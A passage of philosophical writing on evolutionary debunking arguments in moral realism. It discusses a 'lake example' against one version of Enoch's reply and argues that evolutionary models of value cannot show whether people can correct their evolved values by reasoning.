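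The lake example is also a problem for one version of Enoch's reply. Selection there favours a disposition that leaves everyone with less than selfish people would have, so a realist can't assume that evolved attitudes always favour the common good. But the models can't show that people are stuck with such attitudes. Their agents inherit, imitate or adjust their values, but never reject one because an argument shows it to be mistaken. The models therefore don't address one of the main questions in the debate, which is whether people can correct their evolved values by reasoning.
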